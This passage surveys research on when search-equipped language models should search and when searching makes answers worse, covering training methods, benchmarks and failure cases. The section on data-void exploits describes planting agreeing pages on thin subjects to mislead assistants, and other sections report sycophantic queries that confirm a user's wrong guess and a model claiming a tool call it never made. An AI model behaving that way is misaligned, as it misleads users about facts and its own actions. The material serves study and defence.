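Unlike popularity rules and FLARE, Self-RAG changes the model's weights, training the model to write a marker that triggers a search. To build it, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) first gave GPT-4 thousands of requests and asked whether web documents would help produce a better response. They used its judgements to train a smaller model, the critic, which agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds of judgement.

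The critic then inserted a marker into a large set of example answers wherever a search would help, followed by the passages the search returned. The final model trained on these examples by ordinary next-token prediction. The training loss excluded the passages, so the model learned to write the markers but not to memorise the passages.

Before each sentence of an answer, the finished model predicts whether to search. If it writes the marker for "yes", software fetches several passages, and the model drafts one continuation for each. The model then grades each draft on whether the passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the draft and whether the draft is useful. These grades help select the best draft. A developer can also trigger a search whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds a chosen threshold, and Google later did something similar with Gemini 1.5.

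Self-RAG beat a version of ChatGPT with search on four tasks. But its search labels are based on GPT-4's assessment of the request, not on what the smaller model can answer from memory, so two models with very different memories would learn the same search decisions. This may be an advantage for questions about changing facts, since GPT-4 could label a question about current prices as needing a search regardless of what the smaller model has memorised.

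### Rewards that charge for searches

Since about 2025, researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, software scores every attempt, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. The model learns when to search by trial and error, so nobody has to label where a search belongs.

A typical reward gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts a charge λ for each search:

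$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda \times \text{number of searches} & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the model answers from memory, its expected reward is its chance of being right. If it searches *n* times and is then right with probability *q*, its expected reward is *q*(1 − λ*n*). The table applies these formulas to three made-up questions, the last of which needs two searches.

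| Question | Reward from memory | Right after searching | Reward for searching, λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 0.94 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Half-known fact | 0.45 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Obscure fact | 0.10 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 |

With no penalty for searching, the model learns to search every time, even when this raises accuracy by only one percentage point. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, it searches only for the half-known and obscure facts. With a penalty of 0.5, answering from memory earns more reward for all three kinds of fact, and if the three kinds of question are equally common, accuracy falls from 78% to 50%.

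The penalty for searching plays roughly the same role as *C*/*H*, the ratio of a search's drawbacks to the harm of an error. In the earlier examples, that ratio was 0.02 for the office holder and 0.0004 for the dose of a medicine. A model trained with a single penalty can't reflect this difference. The reward is also zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, which encourages guessing for the same reason Kalai and colleagues identified in ordinary tests.

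In practice, training can produce a model that searches too often or too rarely. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with no penalty for searching. By step 50, it searched in nearly every attempt, and by the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence. A model trained with a flat penalty searched much less, but its accuracy stayed below that of the model without one, and training collapsed at around step 250.

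Even a small penalty for searching can do more harm than you would expect from the table. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares the scores of several attempts at the same question, and the standard version rescales the differences. If every attempt is right, only the penalty makes their scores differ, so a gap of 0.05 can affect training as much as the gap between right and wrong on another question. This may be one reason models learn to avoid searches they need.

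### How AdaSearch separates the decision from the search

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, removed the charge and trained the search decision as a task of its own. Their method has three training steps:

1. The model practises answering in two ways. For each question it makes ten attempts with a prompt that asks it to reason and answer from memory, and five with a prompt that lets it search up to three times. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the software compares only attempts made with the same prompt.
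2. The model answers each training question again from memory, several times. If at least half of the answers are right, software labels the question "yes", meaning that memory is enough. Otherwise, the label is "no".
3. A third prompt asks the model to assess "whether your knowledge is sufficient", reason step by step and finish with "yes" or "no". It earns 1 point if this matches the label.

In use, software first gives the model the assessment prompt. It then starts over with the memory prompt if the model answers "yes", or the search prompt if it answers "no". When asked which designer is famous for red-soled shoes, the model answered "yes" to the assessment prompt and then correctly named Christian Louboutin. When asked which parish the English village of Southrey belongs to, it answered "no", searched and found Bardney. A model trained with a penalty for searching answered the Southrey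 question from memory and named the wrong village.

The training set had 8,192 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two standard question collections. Half were questions the untrained model could usually answer from memory. All searches used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

The table shows average results on seven question sets for Qwen2.5, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Search-R1 rewarded only right answers. "Flat charge" used the reward above with λ = 0.05. "Decision bonus" gave extra points for search decisions that matched labels made before training. IKEA, another method from 2025, gave a bonus that shrank with each search and a small reward for wrong answers reached after searching.

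| Method | Right answers | Search decisions right | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 50.0% | 1.64 |
| Flat charge | 33.2% | 69.7% | 0.77 |
| Decision bonus | 34.1% | 74.0% | 1.00 |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 70.3% | 0.88 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 76.3% | 1.08 |

The third column averages the share of correct decisions on questions that needed a search and the share on questions that didn't, so a model that always searches gets 50%. AdaSearch made the best decisions and gave more right answers than the three methods that used penalties or bonuses. Results on a small Llama 3.2 model followed the same pattern.

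Lin and colleagues emphasise a different score, F1, which combines two shares. Precision is how often memory really was enough when the model relied on it, and recall is how many of the questions it could answer from memory it left unsearched:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

AdaSearch scored 54.0 on this measure, compared with 51.3 for the decision bonus. The paper gives 23.1 for a model that never searches, but this seems to be a mistake. Such a model has a recall of 100%, and applying the formula to each question set gives an average of about 36. AdaSearch is still well ahead of that model, though by less than in the published figures.

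Search-R1 still gave the most right answers. Per 100 questions, it made 56 more searches than AdaSearch and got 2.1 more answers right, which is about 27 extra searches for each extra right answer. Always searching is therefore better if a wrong answer is more than about 27 times as bad as an extra search. In the earlier example of the office holder, a wrong answer was 50 times as bad. AdaSearch would be better for questions with lower stakes.

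### Can people read why the model searched?

AdaSearch writes out its reasoning before deciding whether to search, so a user could in principle check it. Lin and colleagues had two other language models read 500 of its answers and look for an explicit judgement of whether it knew enough to answer. One model found such a judgement in 44% of the answers and the other in 48%, compared with about 7% for Search-R1. This is a clear improvement, but more than half of AdaSearch's decisions still came without a usable explanation.

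A readable reason can also be wrong. When asked who wrote the Victorian novel *Lady Audley's Secret*, the model gave "Mrs. Wilkie Collins" from memory, wrote that it could confirm this, and did not search. The author was Mary Elizabeth Braddon. The written check only repeated the same false memory, so it added no evidence.

A related weakness is that the labels count a lucky guess as knowledge. The model wrote that it had no information about Javier Alva Orlandini and searched for his occupation. The researchers list this as an unnecessary search because the model could also produce the right answer, "politician", from memory. But that answer called him a Mexican politician, and he is Peruvian, so searching was the sensible choice.

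It is also unclear how much the written reasoning improves the decisions. A version of AdaSearch trained to write only "yes" or "no" answered slightly more questions correctly than the version that writes its reasoning when both used Qwen2.5 (37.0% against 36.0%), but fewer when both used Llama 3.2 (36.6% against 39.0%).

### Charging only for unnecessary searches

Tang and colleagues kept the penalty for searching but made it depend on the question. During training, their model attempts each question both with and without search. If enough attempts without search succeed, the model loses points for every search. If only attempts with search succeed, it loses points only for searches beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer. If the result is unclear, it loses no points for searching.

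If the penalty is 0.1 per unnecessary search, a right answer after two searches scores 0.8 when memory would have been enough and 1 when the question needed both searches. The penalty applies only to right answers and starts only once accuracy has stopped improving, so the model learns to use search before it learns to search less.

Repeating the comparison throughout training matters because the model gets better at answering from memory. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Training on labels made at the start would have taught the model to search when it no longer needed to.

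With the same small Qwen2.5 model, SAAS got 45.8% of questions right with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 41.2% and 1.47 searches for Search-R1. SAAS gained accuracy while searching less, whereas AdaSearch lost some. These results don't show that SAAS is better than AdaSearch, because the papers score answers differently and neither tests the other's method. On a larger Qwen2.5 model, another method, HiPRAG, was slightly more accurate than SAAS (49.8% against 48.7%) but searched more than twice as often.

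### Reading the decision from the model's internal activity

A model may not need retraining if its internal activity already shows when it needs a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave six open models 900 tasks without tools and recorded which ones the models failed. They trained a simple classifier to predict these failures from internal activity just before the models began to answer. On new tasks, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance.

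To use the prediction, software writes the first sentence of the model's reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and the model continues from there. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average. Telling the models that tools were expensive cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because the models also skipped calls they needed. Asking them to reason about the decision first worked especially badly for the largest Llama model, whose accuracy fell from 83% to 48%. It often described calling a tool without calling it.

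The classifier's advantage over written reasoning fits with two other studies. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that models' own judgments of whether they needed help didn't consistently predict whether they searched, and didn't match how much a search would help. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that a classifier can also predict from a model's internal activity whether it is about to call a tool. A developer could therefore compare the predicted need with the predicted action and step in when they differ.

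Predictions are less accurate on longer, more realistic work. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) tested similar classifiers on records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The classifiers were correct on 75% of the steps for one model and 71% for another, and for both they missed about a quarter of the steps that needed a tool.

### Why fixed answers limit what a model learns

AdaSearch, SAAS and Sun and colleagues' classifier all get their labels by checking the model's answers from memory against an answer key. In the earlier formula, *a* × *u*, *a* is the model's accuracy at the cutoff and *u* is the chance that the fact hasn't changed since. Training with a fixed answer key teaches the model to estimate *a*, but in effect treats *u* as 1.

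In the earlier example of a popular program's newest version, the remembered answer was 95% likely to be right at the cutoff but only 21% likely six months later. If the answer key dated from the cutoff, AdaSearch would label the question "yes" and train the model not to search.

Outdated answer keys can even teach a model to prefer old facts. About a quarter of the changeable answers in Natural Questions were out of date by July 2025. If Qwen2.5 correctly names a new office holder, the old key marks the answer wrong, so the model is trained to search. The search returns the previous office holder from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the key marks that answer correct. Lin and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and many of their questions are about facts that never change.

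The other training sets have much the same gap. Sun and colleagues tested knowledge with very well-known facts, such as the capital of France, and with invented ones that no model could have learned. A classifier trained on these can learn to tell familiar facts from unfamiliar ones, but the examples include no familiar facts that have gone out of date. Elbadry and colleagues trained a similar classifier on positions whose holders had changed, and it predicted those changes well, so the limit comes more from the labels than from the method.

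### Training on change

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) describes a separate classifier trained to predict whether a question's answer can change, regardless of what the model knows. Whether the answer can change was also the best predictor of when GPT-4o searched. The classifier had trouble with superlatives such as "biggest" and with questions that depend on whether a person is still alive. It mistook stable facts for changing ones twice as often as the reverse, so its errors would mostly cause unnecessary searches.

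Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to take dates into account when the right answer depends on them. *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, a 2026 study, trained a legal research model on questions tied to particular points in time. The trained model wrote more than 500 search queries with an explicit time reference, compared with 97 to 227 for other systems built on the same model. The reward covered only the outcome, so the model learned to add dates without being rewarded for it directly. This is good evidence that it learned what to search for, but not that it learned when a search was unnecessary.

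Whether these skills carry over to events after the cutoff probably depends on the kind of question. AdaSearch searched for every question in a set that nobody can answer, while the model trained with a flat penalty for searching did so for only 43%. Ferrando and colleagues found that models tended to treat new song titles as unfamiliar, so a model trained like AdaSearch would probably also search for a new product with a new name. It would be much more likely to miss a change of chief executive at a company it knows well. None of the seven question sets in the AdaSearch study was designed to test that case.

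Commercial assistants have evidently learned more than this, since those in Kale's test searched for about nine in ten changed facts. A developer could train this behaviour with questions whose answers changed after the model's cutoff, so that answering from memory always loses points. The developer would need new questions for each model with a later cutoff, because its training data would include the updated answers.

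A developer could also estimate *a* and *u* separately and multiply them. With AdaSearch's threshold of one half, the model would then give a famous person's birth date from memory but look up the newest version of a program.

Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026), in *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering*, built a system that splits the decision in a similar way. One part determines whether a question needs a search, and another determines whether it concerns the present, a past date or no particular time. They trained the system on 80,145 questions, including pairs that differed only in their time reference. On 770 test questions, it got the same number right as a set of hand-written rules. The system copies its answers from documents and can't answer from a language model's memory, so the test couldn't show whether a language model would make better search decisions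 this way.

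## When does searching make an answer worse?

Searching makes an answer worse when the results lead a model to replace a correct answer, or a justified "I don't know", with something false. This can happen when the question has no answer to find, or when the search returns an outdated page, a page about the wrong person or a page that someone planted.

### Questions without an answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines over-searching as continuing to search when it no longer makes answers more accurate. This covers looking up facts the model already knows and looking for answers that don't exist.

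The test has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The answerable and unanswerable questions are matched for length and subject so that a model can't use either to tell them apart.

| Problem | Questions | Unanswerable example | Answerable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | 292 | Who won the 2030 football World Cup? | Where was the last World Cup held? |
| False premise | 384 | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger have? |
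| Missing context | 512 | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? |

A model handles an unanswerable question correctly if it declines, asks for clarification or points out the mistake. To measure efficiency, the researchers divide the total cost by the number of correct responses:

$$\text{tokens per correct response} = \frac{\sum (g + 0.25x + 500s)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

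Here *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* the number it reads and *s* the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices, with one search costing as much as writing 500 tokens. If the model writes 100 tokens, reads 1,000 and searches twice, the reply costs as much as writing 1,350 tokens. If half of such replies are correct, the score is 2,700.

Nine models answered a set of questions, some of them unanswerable, with and without access to a Wikipedia copy from August 2025. With search, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models correctly declined to answer 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. The cost per correct response doubled, from 382 to 765.

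More than half of the drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 61% to 28%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. If both kinds of error count equally, search lowers overall accuracy only when about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable, a mix that few assistants face.

Some of the marking is also harsh. Someone who asks for the capital of Georgia may well mean the country, and "Tbilisi" would help that person more than a request for clarification. Other failures are clearer. When asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o mini replied from memory that dragons are mythical. After one search, it instead named two lizards, the Australian and Chinese water dragons, that might eat the rat.

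Allowing more than a few searches brought little benefit. When the researchers raised the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from zero to three searches, its overall accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.9%. At a limit of 19, accuracy was 60.1% and the cost per correct response had almost doubled again.

Across six models, correct responses took 70% more searches than necessary. This figure counts every search after the first correct response as unnecessary, even if the model was guessing and another search would have confirmed its answer.

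### What the model searches

Xie and colleagues then gave six models four different sources.

| Source | Right answers | Correct abstentions | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, August 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Noisy web collection without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

The noisy collection hardly changed accuracy, but it more than tripled the cost because models kept searching. The 2018 version of Wikipedia did almost as well as the current one, probably because most of the questions are about facts that don't change. The 2018 version would do much worse on questions about current facts.

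Models gave the most correct answers and the fewest correct abstentions when they searched the live web. One likely reason is that people write about what they know or believe, and seldom about what nobody can know. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that the question had no answer. Models abstained at least 89% of the time when every document suggested this, but less than 20% of the time when every document seemed to offer an answer.

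### Long conversations and remedies

Earlier questions in a conversation affect whether a model abstains. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini the same final questions at the end of conversations of one to nine turns. As conversations grew longer, the model abstained less often if all the earlier questions had answers, but its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly if none did. The cost increased in both cases. An assistant that has just answered eight questions may therefore be more likely to attempt a ninth that has no answer, though the evidence comes from one older model.

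Telling the six models that a question might be unanswerable raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%. Adding examples raised it to 63.4%, and having the model first judge whether the question was answerable raised it to 61.5%. Each method reduced the cost, but also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 to 1.8 points.

The version with examples improves overall accuracy if more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable. The researchers also added invented documents explaining why information was unavailable, but this raised abstention only to 53.8%, and nobody could do it for the whole web.

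### Old pages and unopened results

Outdated pages are a more common danger than impossible questions when an assistant searches for current facts. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched PayPal's site, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

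When Luna used its own search tool, it answered from the short extracts in the search results, without opening a page, 53.6% of the time. In a controlled test of seven model configurations, answers based on extracts alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. For sports questions, the rates among the open models were 20.2% and 2.1%.

The questions on which models skip pages may differ from those on which they read pages carefully, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that reading prevents errors. A second test provides stronger evidence. Google's Gemma 4 endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. The small Qwen3 model still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt, down from 16.

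An assistant that opens a web page may get an outdated copy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested 90 public pages and found that Anthropic's service gave answers based on outdated copies for 20 of them. Only three answers in the control test failed to match. The results for three other services were inconclusive.

Dates in search results are also an unreliable sign of how recent a page's information is. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) restricted Google searches to pages from before a set date, yet 33% of the results contained later information. A page can keep its original date after an update, and a site can put a new date on old text.

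The order of search results can also make an answer worse. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of documents about fictional people and events. In one, some documents named Maren Morrow as the director of a symposium and others named Ines Ashdown, the intended answer. Listing a document with the wrong name above one with the right name, instead of below it, made nine of ten models more likely to give the wrong name. The increase ranged from 7.6 to 66 points and was 26 points for Claude Opus 5.

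When the models received all the relevant documents in full, the order of the documents made almost no difference. When a wrong document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong name in 43% of the trials where it didn't open the right document and in none of the 58 trials where it did.

The researchers allowed only three tool calls per question, and the documents gave little reason to prefer either name. The figures are therefore a better measure of sensitivity to order than of how often a real search goes wrong.

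### The wrong person or the wrong detail

An assistant that searches for a name can mix up two people who share it. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example of Charles Osgood, the name of both an American radio broadcaster and an American psychologist. If an assistant combines pages about both men, the biography can be false even if every sentence has a genuine source.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues measured a broader version of this error in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). They asked each of six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC reports from the same day. Of the 1,497 errors, 4.5% attributed a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, or about one in every 190 answers. Confusion between people with the same name can account for only some of these mistakes.

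Far more often, in 33% of errors, the chatbots found a page on the right subject but with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant crews, but the chatbots answered from English pages that gave 10–12%. The figures could both be correct, because they may count different groups or years, but an assistant should say which one it is giving.

### False and planted content

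False pages can do more damage than old ones. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* tested GPT-5.4 mini on 144 questions using fixed sets of documents. Each set contained the documents needed to answer, and most also contained misleading ones.

| Documents added to the correct ones | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
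| Outdated pages and pages about a related question | 55.6% |
| The same, plus redated old pages and fabricated ones | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

A model can reject many outdated pages by choosing the newest one, but this fails when someone has put a new date on old claims. The model also relied heavily on the web address. Swapping the addresses of true and false documents, with the text unchanged, lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. The false pages had obviously dubious addresses, so false pages on a respectable-looking site might fool the model more often.

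Planted content is most likely to mislead an assistant when there are few other pages on the subject. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studies attacks on such subjects. An attacker spreads an unfamiliar term or a surprising claim, and people then ask an assistant about it. One test question was why so many small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were painted red. If the only pages on the subject come from the attacker, the assistant may find several that agree and mistake them for independent confirmation.

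### Mistakes in the query

A search can also go wrong because the query contains the user's mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that people often search for "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits" instead of "caffeine health effects". The search engine returns pages that match the wording, which seem to confirm what the person already believed.

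Language models do this too. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 42 when the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. Luna's searches became much less likely to return any document that contradicted the user's guess. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect, so the problem is avoidable.

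Chatbots also made many errors when Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered the facts in questions about real news. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false fact 64% of the time, while the one best at spotting false facts caught 80% of them.

A model can introduce an error by putting an old year in its search query. In the May 2025 forum thread *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to its searches. Cursor's prompt contained no date, and telling the model the date seemed to help.

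An unclear instruction can cause the same fault even when the prompt includes the date. Chat-ui's developers had told models in this open-source chat program to use the actual year for past events, "not today's year". According to chat-ui's *Fix MCP search tools using outdated dates in date-range parameters*, models took this as a ban on the current year and limited their searches to old dates. These are individual reports and don't show how common the fault is.

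### When memory and a page disagree

Early experiments on whether a model follows its memory or a passage that contradicts it gave very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of these experiments. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced a name in a passage, and models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. Jian Xie and colleagues (2024) instead wrote fluent passages supporting the false answer, and models followed the passage 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, though the experiments also used different models.

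A plausible falsehood can still mislead newer models. *Three Regimes* also cites a test in which GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from memory. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a convincing passage that contradicted its memory.

*Task Matters* (2025) found that models also make the opposite mistake, continuing to draw on memory when the task required them to use only the passage. In 8% of the chatbots' errors on BBC news, the model overrode the retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. These errors made up about 1% of all answers, so wrongly trusting memory over a page seems fairly rare for fresh news.

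Which source should win depends on how likely the page would be to make its claim if the claim were false:

$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{page makes the claim if true})}{P(\text{page makes the claim if false})}$$

In a case from Walters and colleagues, the prompt contained both an old statement that the footballer Anthony Gordon played for Newcastle United and his current Wikipedia page, which named Barcelona. The model should answer from the page. Suppose it initially assigns a 1% chance to a move to Barcelona. Wikipedia would name Barcelona 95% of the time if he had moved there, and perhaps once in 10,000 times if he hadn't. The page then raises the chance to about 99%.

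Some models still kept the old club in cases like this. In the small Qwen3 model's failures, the new club ranked ahead of the old one partway through the layers, but the old club overtook it near the end. The model had evidently processed the new information without using it in its answer. The old club was also in the prompt, so memory wasn't the only source of the error.

In a case from Xie and colleagues, Kimi-K2 should have trusted its memory over a search result. Asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis, it correctly replied from memory that nobody had verified a location. After one search, it gave precise coordinates for the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania, as the most promising site. Enthusiasts publish such theories whether or not Atlantis existed, so the ratio in the formula is close to 1 and the page should barely change the model's answer. A real discovery would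 also have produced excavation reports and worldwide news coverage, which the assistant could look for.

An assistant should give its memory more weight when the fact is stable and well documented, and when people would publish the contrary claim even if it were false. Confidence alone shouldn't decide whether it trusts memory over a search result, because a model can be just as confident in an outdated fact.

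### What an empty search shows

If a search for a name finds nothing, the name may be invented, or it may be real and the search missed it. Suppose half of the unfamiliar names users ask about are real, and searches find nothing for 95% of the invented ones. If searches also miss 5% of the real names, an empty result leaves a 5% chance that the name is real. If they miss 60% of the real names, as they might for village officials or products launched last week, that chance rises to 39%.

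Searches can miss information that exists. Failure to find adequate material caused 39% of the chatbots' errors on BBC news, even though the BBC had reported every event and search engines index its site well. Some of these searches returned poor material rather than nothing. The failures were concentrated on local details and little-known names. Accuracy was also lower in Hindi (79%) than in the other five languages (89–91%).

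Finding no results for a name is usually weak evidence that the person or product doesn't exist. An assistant should say that it found no record of the name, and add what it searched for if that would help the user. It shouldn't say that the person or product isn't real, or guess at an answer.

An empty search result is stronger evidence that something doesn't exist when the source should be complete, such as a package registry. It is also stronger when there has been time for reports to appear. Finding no reports a day after a president was supposedly captured is strong evidence that it didn't happen, but finding none after five minutes is not.

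### How to recover from a bad search

An assistant should start with a query that leaves out the user's guess, and take any year in the query from the current date in its prompt. For an important present-day fact, it should open the page and check when the information was true. Before combining sources about a person, it should check that they agree on a detail besides the name, such as an employer or profession.

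If the first search fails, the next one should try something different, such as another spelling, the local language or an official list. But models can keep repeating an approach that has failed. When Xiao and Yu gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Next a record of ten unproductive earlier steps, it switched to a productive approach in only 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral searches. The effect was much smaller in the other models they tested.

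When pages conflict, the assistant should first check whether they describe different dates, places or groups. It should then look for the original source, because ten sites that copied one report count as one piece of evidence. If the conflict remains, it should give both claims with their dates and say which it finds more credible and why.

General instructions to be critical help some models and hurt others. When a user had guessed wrong, telling GLM-5, an open Chinese model, to look for evidence against its leading answer raised its accuracy by 30 points. The same instruction lowered MiniMax M2.5's accuracy by 10.5 points, even though the model opened more of the contrary evidence.

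When some documents were fabricated and their addresses were visible, having GPT-5.4 mini filter the documents before answering raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. With only outdated and loosely related pages, filtering lowered accuracy slightly, from 55.6% to 52.8%. Developers therefore need to test such safeguards on their own model and search tool.

Most of these faults are reasons to search better rather than less, because an assistant that stopped searching to avoid bad pages would lose far more correct answers than it gained. With search turned off, the chatbots' accuracy on BBC news fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. In Walters and colleagues' controlled test, search raised claim-checking accuracy by 27 to 42 points.

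Even a perfect search finds nothing when a question has no answer, and searching can make an answer worse when the search tool is worse than the model's memory. On 144 questions with fast-changing answers, GPT-5.4 got 48.6% right from memory, 70.1% with OpenAI's own search and only 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. The open model Qwen3.8-27B improved from 16.7% from memory to 31.9% with DuckDuckGo. The same search tool can therefore help a model that knows little and harm one that knows more. Until the developer fixes such a tool, the stronger model would do better to answer these questions from memory and say how old its information is.
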